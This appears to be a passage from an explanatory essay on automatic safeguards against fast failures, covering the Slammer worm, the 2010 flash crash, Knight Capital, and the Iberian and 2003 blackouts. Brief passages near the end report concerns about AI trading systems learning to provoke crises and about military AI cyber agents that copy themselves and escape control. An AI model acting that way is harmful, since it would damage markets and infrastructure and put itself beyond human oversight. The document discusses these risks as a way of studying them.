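A defence that stopped the spread after one minute would have limited the outbreak to 133 machines. One that took two minutes would have allowed more than a hundred times as many infections, and by three minutes almost every vulnerable machine would already have been infected.

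The real outbreak followed this curve at first, then slowed because the networks filled up. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for replies from the addresses it tried, and in July 2001 it took about 37 minutes to double. Slammer did not wait, so it was limited mainly by the capacity of the connections. Early on, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 copies a second. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the total levelled off after about three minutes at somewhat more than 55 million. New infections were competing with old ones for the same connections, and some networks had shut down under the load. This congestion also caused most of the damage. In the model, the worm reaches 90% of the machines after 2 minutes and 45 seconds, but the measurements show only that the real worm did so within ten minutes.

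### The human response

People reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, and Berkeley Lab's *Lab Quickly Clamps Down on Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the laboratory contained its outbreak within two hours of discovering it. But an hour is more than 400 times Slammer's initial doubling time. Moore and colleagues found that the filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had reached almost all of them before the first filter was in place.

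Slammer was also unusually easy to filter. Its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed, so operators could block it with little disruption. If the worm had travelled over the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer was also easy to detect because it kept sending copies after there were no machines left to infect. Moore and colleagues estimate that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. An attacker could have used those machines later.

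### From a prediction to a required reaction time

Slammer confirmed a prediction made about five months earlier. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted the logistic equation to measurements of Code Red and argued that better-engineered worms could spread in minutes or even tens of seconds. They concluded that "no human-mediated counter-response is possible" against the fastest of these. At the time, defenders identified new worms mainly by discussing them on a few email lists. This took at least hours, and an attacker could also disable the lists.

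They proposed an internet equivalent of the US Centers for Disease Control, with automatic sensors to detect an outbreak and software agents across the network to block it. They could not say who should control these agents, or who would be liable if the agents blocked something harmless, and automatic network defence still raises both questions.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated outbreaks in *Internet Quarantine*, a study already in progress before Slammer appeared, to find out how fast such a system would have to be. Their model internet had 4.3 billion addresses, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second, the rate they assumed for Code Red. With these settings the number of infections doubles about every 14 minutes, which is faster than the real Code Red spread. They defined reaction time as the time from a machine's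 infection until every other machine had received the warning and begun blocking.

They ran at least 100 simulations for each setting, because luck in the first few infections makes a large difference. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average and 80% at the 95th percentile. The researchers used the 95th percentile throughout, since a system designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. They counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

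The simulations compared two defences. Address blocking, which refuses all traffic from machines known to have the worm, had to react within 20 minutes to be completely effective against Code Red. Content filtering, which refuses any message containing the worm's recognisable code, had up to two hours to react.

The gap arises because address blocking has to block each infected machine separately. An infected machine can infect others until it is blocked, and in the simulation it takes about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. If the system reacts within 20 minutes, each machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Twenty minutes is 1.44 doubling times of the simulated worm, the same limit as for the proportional corrections discussed earlier, and address blocking also requires defenders to keep correcting. Content filtering is closer to an emergency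 stop, because one detection is enough to block every copy.

Faster worms leave defenders less time. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, keeping infections to 10% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second required address blocking within three minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 addresses a second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes. The faster simulated worm doubled every 8.3 seconds, almost exactly Slammer's pace, but Slammer had about a fifth as many targets, which shortens the two minutes by roughly 20 seconds. Defenders would therefore have had about 100 seconds to detect Slammer, diagnose it, decide what to do and do it, at half past midnight on the American east coast. With address blocking, they would have had to block each infected machine within about 12 seconds. No organisation of people can work at that speed, so the case for automatic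 containment is strong for any worm this fast.

### Gaps in coverage

These reaction times assume that every machine takes part in the defence. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial deployment, using a map of the more than 11,000 networks that made up the internet in July 2001. They gave the defenders two hours to start filtering content, which had been enough to hold Code Red to 1% when everyone took part. With filters around the customers of three-quarters of the networks, the worm infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by only the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because most traffic passes through them.

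However, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against the worm that tried 100 addresses a second, no matter how quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm kept spreading along the rest. To do better, the defenders would need the cooperation of whoever controls the remaining paths.

Davis-Besse was a small example of the same problem. The company that ran the plant had an automatic barrier, a firewall already set to block the port Slammer used. But the worm came in through a consultant's separate line into the company's network, which bypassed the firewall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had alerted plant operators to such connections in February 2002. The company's IT staff dealt with the alert but did not tell the plant's computer engineers.

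### Six months to install a patch

Nobody could have contained Slammer by hand once it was spreading, but people had half a year beforehand to prevent the outbreak. Microsoft (2002) published a patch for the flaw on 24 July 2002 (the NRC says 10 July), rated the problem critical and told administrators to install the patch immediately. Microsoft released another update in October that also protected against the worm.

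Many owners did not act on the warning, and some may not have known that it concerned them. According to press reports collected by Converge Digest (2003), Microsoft had included the flawed code in other products, such as Office XP, and had failed to patch some of its own servers. The engineers responsible for Davis-Besse's computers had not heard of the patch.

Patching reduces the number of machines a worm can infect and also slows its spread, because its random scans find fewer vulnerable machines. Staniford and colleagues saw this when Code Red became active again on 1 August 2001. Each infected machine initially found about 0.7 vulnerable machines an hour, compared with 1.8 in July, which suggested that owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable machines in between.

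In the logistic model, more patching would have slowed Slammer. If the owners of 90% of the 75,000 machines had installed the patch, the doubling time would have risen to 85 seconds and the worm would have taken about 18 minutes to infect half of the remaining 7,500. Operators who began filtering after an hour would still have been too late, although only a tenth as many machines would have been infected. With 99% patched, the doubling time would have been about 14 minutes. The worm would have reached only about 19 machines after an hour, and people could have stopped it if their filters covered enough of the network.

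Few defenders manage to patch 99% of machines, and a worm might exploit a flaw that has no patch. Limiting what each machine can do helps in both cases. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal by Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard to restrict how quickly a computer can open connections to machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had this limit, worms could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on ordinary use. A tenfold slowdown alone would have given Slammer a doubling time of 85 seconds, still too fast for people to respond. Combined with patches on 90% of machines, it would have produced the same 14-minute doubling time as 99% patching, and filters applied by hand after an hour could have worked.

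## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading pauses that followed

On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", American share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. The futures market had an automatic barrier, which the internet as a whole had lacked when Slammer struck.

### Half an hour of trading

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with investors already nervous about Greek debt, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the volume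 traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon wanted to resell the contracts but found few other buyers, so they sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Like the feedback systems discussed earlier, the program worked with a delay, but it amplified the disturbance instead of correcting it.

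Meanwhile, outstanding offers to buy E-Minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40, and to about 1,000 over the next four minutes or so, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser on how the regulators did their analysis. Traders could easily have missed this, because the offers closest to the current price had stayed stable for most of the day and only the more distant ones had decreased.

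At 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second. The last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, as the falling price triggered stop orders, which are instructions investors leave with an exchange to sell automatically if the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The exchange had an automatic safeguard against this chain reaction, called stop logic, which paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place (IFM, 2011). CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the market reopened at about 1,056.50 and then rose by more than 40 points.

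The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out why the market was crashing, but it interrupted the chain of stop orders and gave buyers, many of them computers, a chance to make new offers. A single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the recovery did not depend on the big seller leaving the market. According to Berman, that firm sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering.

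The pause applied only to futures, and the worst trading in individual shares came afterwards. Some shares sold for a penny. Procter & Gamble fell 23%, then was down 36% a minute later. Berman remarks that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy it at the 23% discount. The rule for halting trading on all stock exchanges required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

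SEC staff asked buyers who had left the market why they had stopped trading. Many said that prices were moving so fast that they could not tell a real crash from a fault in their data. They could not trade safely on faulty data, and did not necessarily want to trade in a real crash. Many firms also had their own automatic pauses, which went off at different moments. Each pause protected the firm that had installed it, but together they removed the buyers from the market. The safeguards therefore helped produce simultaneous action that nobody had planned.

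People noticed the crash within minutes, but regulators took almost five months to explain it. Their preliminary report of 18 May contained no real explanation, and the SEC needed three months just to assemble the stock exchanges' records. The futures exchange could stop its part of the crash in seconds because its stop logic pauses trading when prices move too sharply, whatever the cause.

### The dispute over causes

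The regulators did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The firm denied responsibility in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, saying that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the price had risen during part of its selling. Berman's figures confirm the second point, but it is a weaker defence than it seems, because the regulators did not claim that each sale pushed the price down directly. In Berman's account, the order changed the behaviour of other traders, and the effect took several minutes to spread through the futures market and then into shares.

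Others blamed high-frequency traders. Berman rejects both the claim that they caused the crash and the industry's claim that they steady the market. Seventeen of these firms accounted for 40–50% of the value of share trading that day, about their usual proportion. They bought and sold along with everyone else, became net sellers as prices fell, and traded much less after 2:45.

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged another suspect in the crash, the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. Encyclopedia.pub reports that he faced 22 criminal counts, some for "spoofing", or placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, to create a false impression of supply. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. His fake orders made the market look weaker on the day of the crash, but according to the authorities he had switched his program off about five minutes before the lowest price.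 He may have contributed to the crash, but he could hardly have caused it alone. The sell order, the spoofing and the nervousness about Greece are compatible explanations, and all of them depend on buyers being able to leave the market within minutes.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Two years later, software at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, malfunctioned for 45 minutes while staff looked on. According to the SEC's order penalizing the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code in late July on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but forgot the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the amount the customer wanted. In 2005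 Knight had moved the code that kept track of that amount, and nobody had tested Power Peg since.

The new code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at almost 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

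From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in. Under the argument from speed, a warning of this kind is unusable. The e-mails were accurate and reached the right company early, but nobody there treated them as a warning.

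Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources and they could not tell where the positions came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses grow faster. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and the SEC concluded that it needed one.

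Neither disconnecting the system nor enforcing a limit on the account would have required a diagnosis. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. A limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary business, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the trading in about 40 seconds. People had enough time to stop the failure, but they lost it because they tried to understand the fault first.

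### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

Some price movements end before anyone could notice them. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, claim that markets behave differently at such speeds. An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), describes how they searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes, in which a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and for "spikes", in which it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events, an average of at least 12 per trading day.

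The events lasting more than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which large events are rarer than small ones by a fixed ratio. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in check. Johnson and colleagues infer that below this threshold people can no longer influence prices, and the market changes from a mix of humans and machines to machines alone.

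They argue that this happens because fast programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same strategy. In their model, traders choose from a limited number of strategies based on recent price movements. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders share one, their actions partly cancel out, and price swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders. If there are more traders than strategies, groups of traders buy or sell together and the swings grow in proportion to the number of traders. A hundredfold increase in traders then makes the swings 100 times larger instead of 10 times larger.

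The data do not identify who traded, however, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations may be possible. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes the crashes to the market's rules. American regulations protect only the best price on each exchange, and an order called an intermarket sweep lets a trader move very quickly through the worse prices on one exchange. A person can send such an order with one click, so the resulting crash may take 25 milliseconds even when a human spent several minutes deciding to trade.

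Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, also doubt that fast reactions are the main cause. They studied 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, almost a third of them in American Airlines shares on a single day of frantic buying. The largest price jumps tended to involve small amounts of trading, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened before the events began. This suggests that prices jumped because so few offers were left that even a small order could move the price a long way. Both human and automated traders can create such a gap by cancelling their offers. Henrichs and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms, and say that settling the matter would require a full record of orders.

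The evidence for a separate "all-machine phase" is therefore weak. But no person can interrupt one of these events, whatever starts it, because it lasts half a second. Most do little harm, since they affect one stock and move its price by around 1%.

### How the present barriers buy time

After the crash, US regulators first introduced a five-minute trading pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes. They later replaced this rule with price bands and revised the market-wide halts. The SEC also adopted a rule in November 2010, which Knight broke, requiring brokers to check orders before sending them.

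| Barrier | What sets it off | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands | The price of a large company's stock stays for 15 seconds at a limit, normally 5% from its recent average | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes each time |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | The rest of the day |
| Pre-trade limit | An order looks mistaken, or would exceed the firm's credit or capital limit | Until somebody at the firm has checked it |
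| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit cuts a firm off from an exchange | Until the exchange reconnects the firm |

The price bands restrict prices even before trading pauses, because no trade may take place outside them. A share can't fall to a penny in a second, and a typing error can't cause a trade beyond the limit. The five-minute pause then gives traders time to check for news and make sure their data are correct, since doubts about the data had driven buyers away in 2010. The 15-minute halt gives firms time to telephone each other and raise money.

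Pre-trade limits and kill switches restrict one firm while everyone else keeps trading. A pre-trade limit protects better against a fault like Knight's because it works without anyone noticing that something is wrong. A manual kill switch does nothing until someone presses it, and Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop their system.

### Halts that made people sell

China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening, then reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days, and said it had done more harm than good.

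Economists call this the magnet effect. An investor who may need cash that day has a reason to sell before the market closes, and so does everyone else. Their sales bring the closure nearer, which makes the rest more anxious to sell. The Chinese rule made this worse by placing the limits only two percentage points apart. Once the first halt began, everyone knew that a slight further fall would close the market and leave them unable to sell, and they used the 15-minute halt to prepare to sell.

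The halt was probably not the only cause. A ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and investors were worried about the economy and the currency. American experience also suggests that halts don't always attract selling. US exchanges stopped trading at the 7% limit four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the index never fell as far as the next limit, 13%. The wider gap between limits may have helped, and so may the fact that the second halt would also have lasted only 15 minutes, but four cases during a single crisis can't show which.

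Halting one security can also disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges imposed almost 1,300 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and should trade at about the value of that basket. Traders who could not get current prices for some of the shares did not know what a fund was worth, so they did not trade it. Encyclopedia.pub notes that the prices of many funds diverged from their underlying value. The price bands, which were designed to prevent a repeat of 2010, caused some of the same uncertainty that morning.

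### AI traders that behave alike

Central banks worry that AI will make traders more similar. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, that firms relying on a few models or data sources could take the same positions and then sell together in a crisis. It added that a trading system might learn that crises are profitable and act to cause them. Kim and colleagues found that language models often give the same wrong answers, which makes the first worry plausible. Johnson's model shows how crowding into a few strategies could enlarge price swings, whether or not it is a good account of 2006–2011.

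Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of human traders. The models relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, although they did herd when instructed to maximise profit. This is reassuring about panics that spread by imitation, but less so about common-mode failure, because models that don't observe each other's trades will still sell together if they receive the same news and interpret it in the same way.

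Nobody can yet say how similar real AI traders are. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance and lacked the data to do it well. Limits on individual firms would not detect many firms selling at once. If 100 firms each sell $50 million of shares, each may be within its own limit, but together they sell $5 billion, more than the order that preceded the 2010 crash. Price bands and market-wide halts would still work, because they respond to the price regardless of who is selling or why.

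### Cancelled trades and central operators

In 2010 the exchanges could undo much of the damage by cancelling trades. They cancelled nearly 21,000, according to PLANSPONSOR, those at prices more than 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. They could do this because a share is an entry in a record, and in 2010 a sale became final only three days after the trade. The remedy was crude, because somebody who had sold at a 59% loss got nothing back, and a firm that had bought cheaply and resold could have one of those trades cancelled and be stuck with the other. Some traders had stayed out of the market that afternoon because they feared this. Exchanges later set clearer rules in advance for cancelling trades, and when Knight asked for relief in 2012, they cancelled its trades in only six stocks. Knight bore the rest of the loss and survived on a $400 million rescue by other financial firms.

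It also mattered that the E-Mini trades on a single exchange, so one pause halted all trading in it. This also made the diagnosis faster, since the CFTC assembled the E-Mini's records in a few weeks. Shares traded in many places, and when one exchange slowed down, orders could go to another with even fewer buyers. CME Group (2010) responded to the regulators' report by calling for uniform price limits and pauses in all share markets. The price bands and market-wide halts now apply on every US stock exchange, so traders can no longer escape a pause by sending their orders elsewhere.

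## Power grids: collapse in seconds, operators who need minutes

Operators cannot pause an electricity grid while they work out what is wrong, because power stations have to match what customers use at every moment. Engineers therefore automated the fastest defensive tasks long ago and left people the ones that can wait a few minutes. Even with these automatic defenses, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about a minute and a half on 28 April 2025.

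### Layers of defence

On most large grids the big generators turn in step, which keeps the current alternating at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a power station fails, the remaining generators have to deliver more energy than their turbines supply, so they slow down. The frequency then falls across the whole grid until supply and demand balance again. Several layers of defence are designed to restore that balance, each on its own timescale.

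| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Within about a tenth of a second | Disconnect a faulty line or machine before it suffers damage |
| Inertia | At once, for a few seconds | Heavy spinning machines give up some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency |
| Automatic frequency response | Within seconds, and fully within about 30 seconds in continental Europe | Raises the output of power stations and batteries |
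| Automatic load shedding | Within about a second of the frequency passing a set limit | Disconnects blocks of customers |
| Control-room operators | Within minutes | Start power stations, switch lines, change the trade with neighbouring grids |
| Restart | Over hours or days | Rebuilds a dead grid piece by piece |

Inertia provides very little time. Let *H* be the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output, *s* the missing share of that output and f₀ the normal frequency. Until another layer acts, the frequency changes at the rate

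df/dt = −s·f₀ / (2H)

If a European grid with an inertia constant *H* of four seconds loses a tenth of its power, its frequency falls from 50 hertz at 0.625 hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz, where load shedding usually begins, after 1.6 seconds. Doubling the inertia would add another 1.6 seconds, which helps automatic controls but is still too little time for an operator to act.

Voltage needs separate control. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a grid, while voltage varies from place to place and depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing any work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltages tend to be high on a lightly loaded grid. Operators can lower them by absorbing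 reactive power with generators or with large coils called shunt reactors.

### The Iberian blackout: a slow morning and 84 seconds

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), in which ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the official investigation.

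The trouble built up over hours. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, dates the first increase in voltage swings to about 9 a.m. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate between different parts of the European grid, first for five minutes and later for three. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines. This stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power. By 12:32 the grid looked normal again. According to Digital Substation, it had also passed the standard safety test all morning, meaning the operators calculated that it could survive the loss of any single component.

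The American research institute EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in where the blame falls, paid for the study. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. The software that warns operators about dangerous conditions typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. Even on a five-minute cycle, operators would have made a dozen changes between runs, faster than anyone could check the consequences.

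The collapse itself took 84 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces begin to disconnect (928 MW within about a second) |
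| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the Iberian grid collapses |

Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When about 500 MW of these plants reduced output after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Relays then disconnected other plants to protect them from the high voltage. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more plants. The second large loss of generation came 19 seconds after the first, and the third began one second after that.

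An operator who noticed the Granada failure immediately would have had 27 seconds before the total collapse. The voltage in Spain exceeded its nominal level by more than 10% for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the legal blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The European rules for classifying incidents exclude high voltage that lasts less than 30 seconds, so this did not count as a voltage violation.

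### Why the automatic defences failed

Load shedding started on time in Spain and Portugal, in the three seconds after 12:33:18, as the frequency dropped to 48 hertz (ENTSO-E, 2025). But engineers had designed it for a shortage of power, and this was mainly a voltage problem. Continental Europe keeps reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, more than the roughly 2,500 MW that Spain lost before it fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. Disconnecting customers also leaves lines more lightly loaded. EPRI warns that in grids with weak voltage control, load shedding tends to make excessive voltage worse and can speed up a collapse, though nobody has shown how much it contributed on 28 April.

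The relays at the power plants contributed to the collapse. Each protected its own plant, but together they disconnected the generators that were holding the voltage down, much as trading firms' automatic pauses had removed buyers from the stock market in 2010. Some relays reacted instantly to voltage spikes that would have passed, and at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules, according to Digital Substation. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts and others up to 440.

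The equipment that could have lowered the voltage had no automatic control. At 12:32 Spain was using about 58% of the capacity of its shunt reactors, and ENTSO-E found that operators had no time to connect the rest by hand. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the oscillations had briefly made the voltage too low. The French operator has automatic switching on about half of its comparable equipment. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch in quick succession, which EPRI says helped prevent a collapse. ENTSO-E's panel now recommends automatic reactors. According to its simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but much more inertia would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with its neighbours' grids.

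People had earlier chances to act. In recordings that EPRI reviewed, Spanish operators discussed a shortage of power stations able to control voltage in the south, and mentioned the market's rules as an obstacle to starting more of them. It is unclear whether they thought they could override those rules. Years earlier, Spain's grid operator had recognised that wind and solar plants should help control voltage. The plants were already technically able to do this, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the grid operator was still waiting for the regulator's approval to require it when the blackout came.

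### Fifteen hours to restart

The first line from France was live again at 12:44, but Portugal's transmission grid was not fully restored until 00:22 the next day, and Spain's until about 04:00. Spain's restoration took about 660 times as long as the collapse. A few power stations can start without outside electricity, and operators use them to build small islands of supply, which they then join together. Portugal has two such stations, and both failed at first, starting only at 16:11 and 17:26. Several of these islands of supply in Spain collapsed and had to take power from neighbouring regions. Distribution companies and power stations also lost their telephone links, so people who needed to coordinate each step could not always reach one another.

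The Iberian blackout satisfies the first premise of the argument from speed, because 84 seconds was too short for any human response. It does not satisfy the third, because operators were able to reverse the collapse, although this took until the next morning.

### An hour without alarms: 14 August 2003

The operators at the centre of the 2003 North American blackout had plenty of time. At FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, the control room's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's main lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and no alarm sounded. The official account, the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how callers from neighbouring companies mentioned odd readings, which the operators discounted because their own system showed nothing unusual.

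At 4:05:57 p.m. an overloaded fourth line disconnected. The failure then spread through eight US states and Ontario in about seven minutes, leaving some 50 million people without power. The task force judged that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout. Operators can do that within minutes, and they had an hour after losing the first line, but throughout that hour they didn't know they had a decision to make.

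FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers behind the alarms had failed, but did not tell the operators. The company also ran Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant that the Slammer worm had reached seven months earlier, after its computer staff failed to pass on another warning. Both problems have a simple remedy. For example, if the alarm system had sent the control room a test signal every minute, the operators would have noticed when the signals stopped.

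### Designing around the operator

Nuclear engineers plan for the time operators need to respond. British regulators' *Safety Assessment Principles* sets a simpler test than the American standard on operator response times described earlier. If a fault needs a response in less than about half an hour, the safety systems should start automatically and need no human help. German plants also follow a 30-minute rule.

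A trained operator usually needs far less than half an hour to find a switch. The extra time allows for emergencies in which the crew misreads an instrument or disagrees about the cause. A crew that acts correctly within five minutes in 95 out of 100 emergencies is performing well, but if it were a reactor's only protection, the core would be unprotected in the other five.

By this standard, the Spanish shunt reactors should never have depended on manual switching. The Ohio case is less clear. The operators had an hour from the first line failure but only 24 minutes from the third, so a strict half-hour rule would have required an automatic scheme to disconnect customers around Cleveland.

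The rule does not stop people from interfering. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling water began to flow automatically about two minutes into the accident. Operators cut it back a few minutes later because they wrongly believed the reactor had too much water, and about half of the core melted. Operators can cause harm as well as prevent it during the first minutes, when they know least about what is happening.

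### Attacks on several sites at once

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component. An attacker can try to get around this by striking many components together.

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, striking all three within half an hour. The companies restored supply within about six hours by sending crews to the substations to close the switches by hand. This worked because the switches still worked without the computer network and the companies employed people who knew how to operate them. A company that relied entirely on remote control would have needed much longer, and even a well-staffed one would have faced a queue of repairs if the attackers had struck ten times as many substations.

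Investigators later found that the attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. As in the takeover scenarios, the attack could have failed at any time during that preparation, but the half-hour strike left the companies almost no chance to prevent the outage, though they could still shorten it.

Ten years later, attackers in Poland struck more targets but achieved less. On 29 December 2025, during a spell of frost and snowstorms, they hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer incident response team, says the attacks' aim was purely destructive and compares them to arson. But electricity and heat kept flowing. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini,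 2026) reports that the attackers disrupted only communications.

A wind farm can keep generating after it loses contact with the grid company because its turbine controls are on site. At the heat plant, security software automatically blocked the attackers' destructive program when they tried to run it. Size also mattered, since thirty farms of 30 MW each, for example, would produce at most 900 MW, less than a third of the sudden loss for which the continental grid keeps reserves. To exceed those reserves, an attacker would need either far more small sites or a few very large ones, which are usually better protected.

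The full extent of the attack took a long time to emerge. In August 2026 CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had been a target that December. The investigation of that plant lasted more than three months.

### Military AI agents and the case for manual fallback

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue that AI could make such attacks much harder to end. Their 2025 paper, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, considers AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations without human direction. A robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a program needs neither. If the program can copy itself to machines around the world, defenders have to find every copy before they can be sure it is gone.

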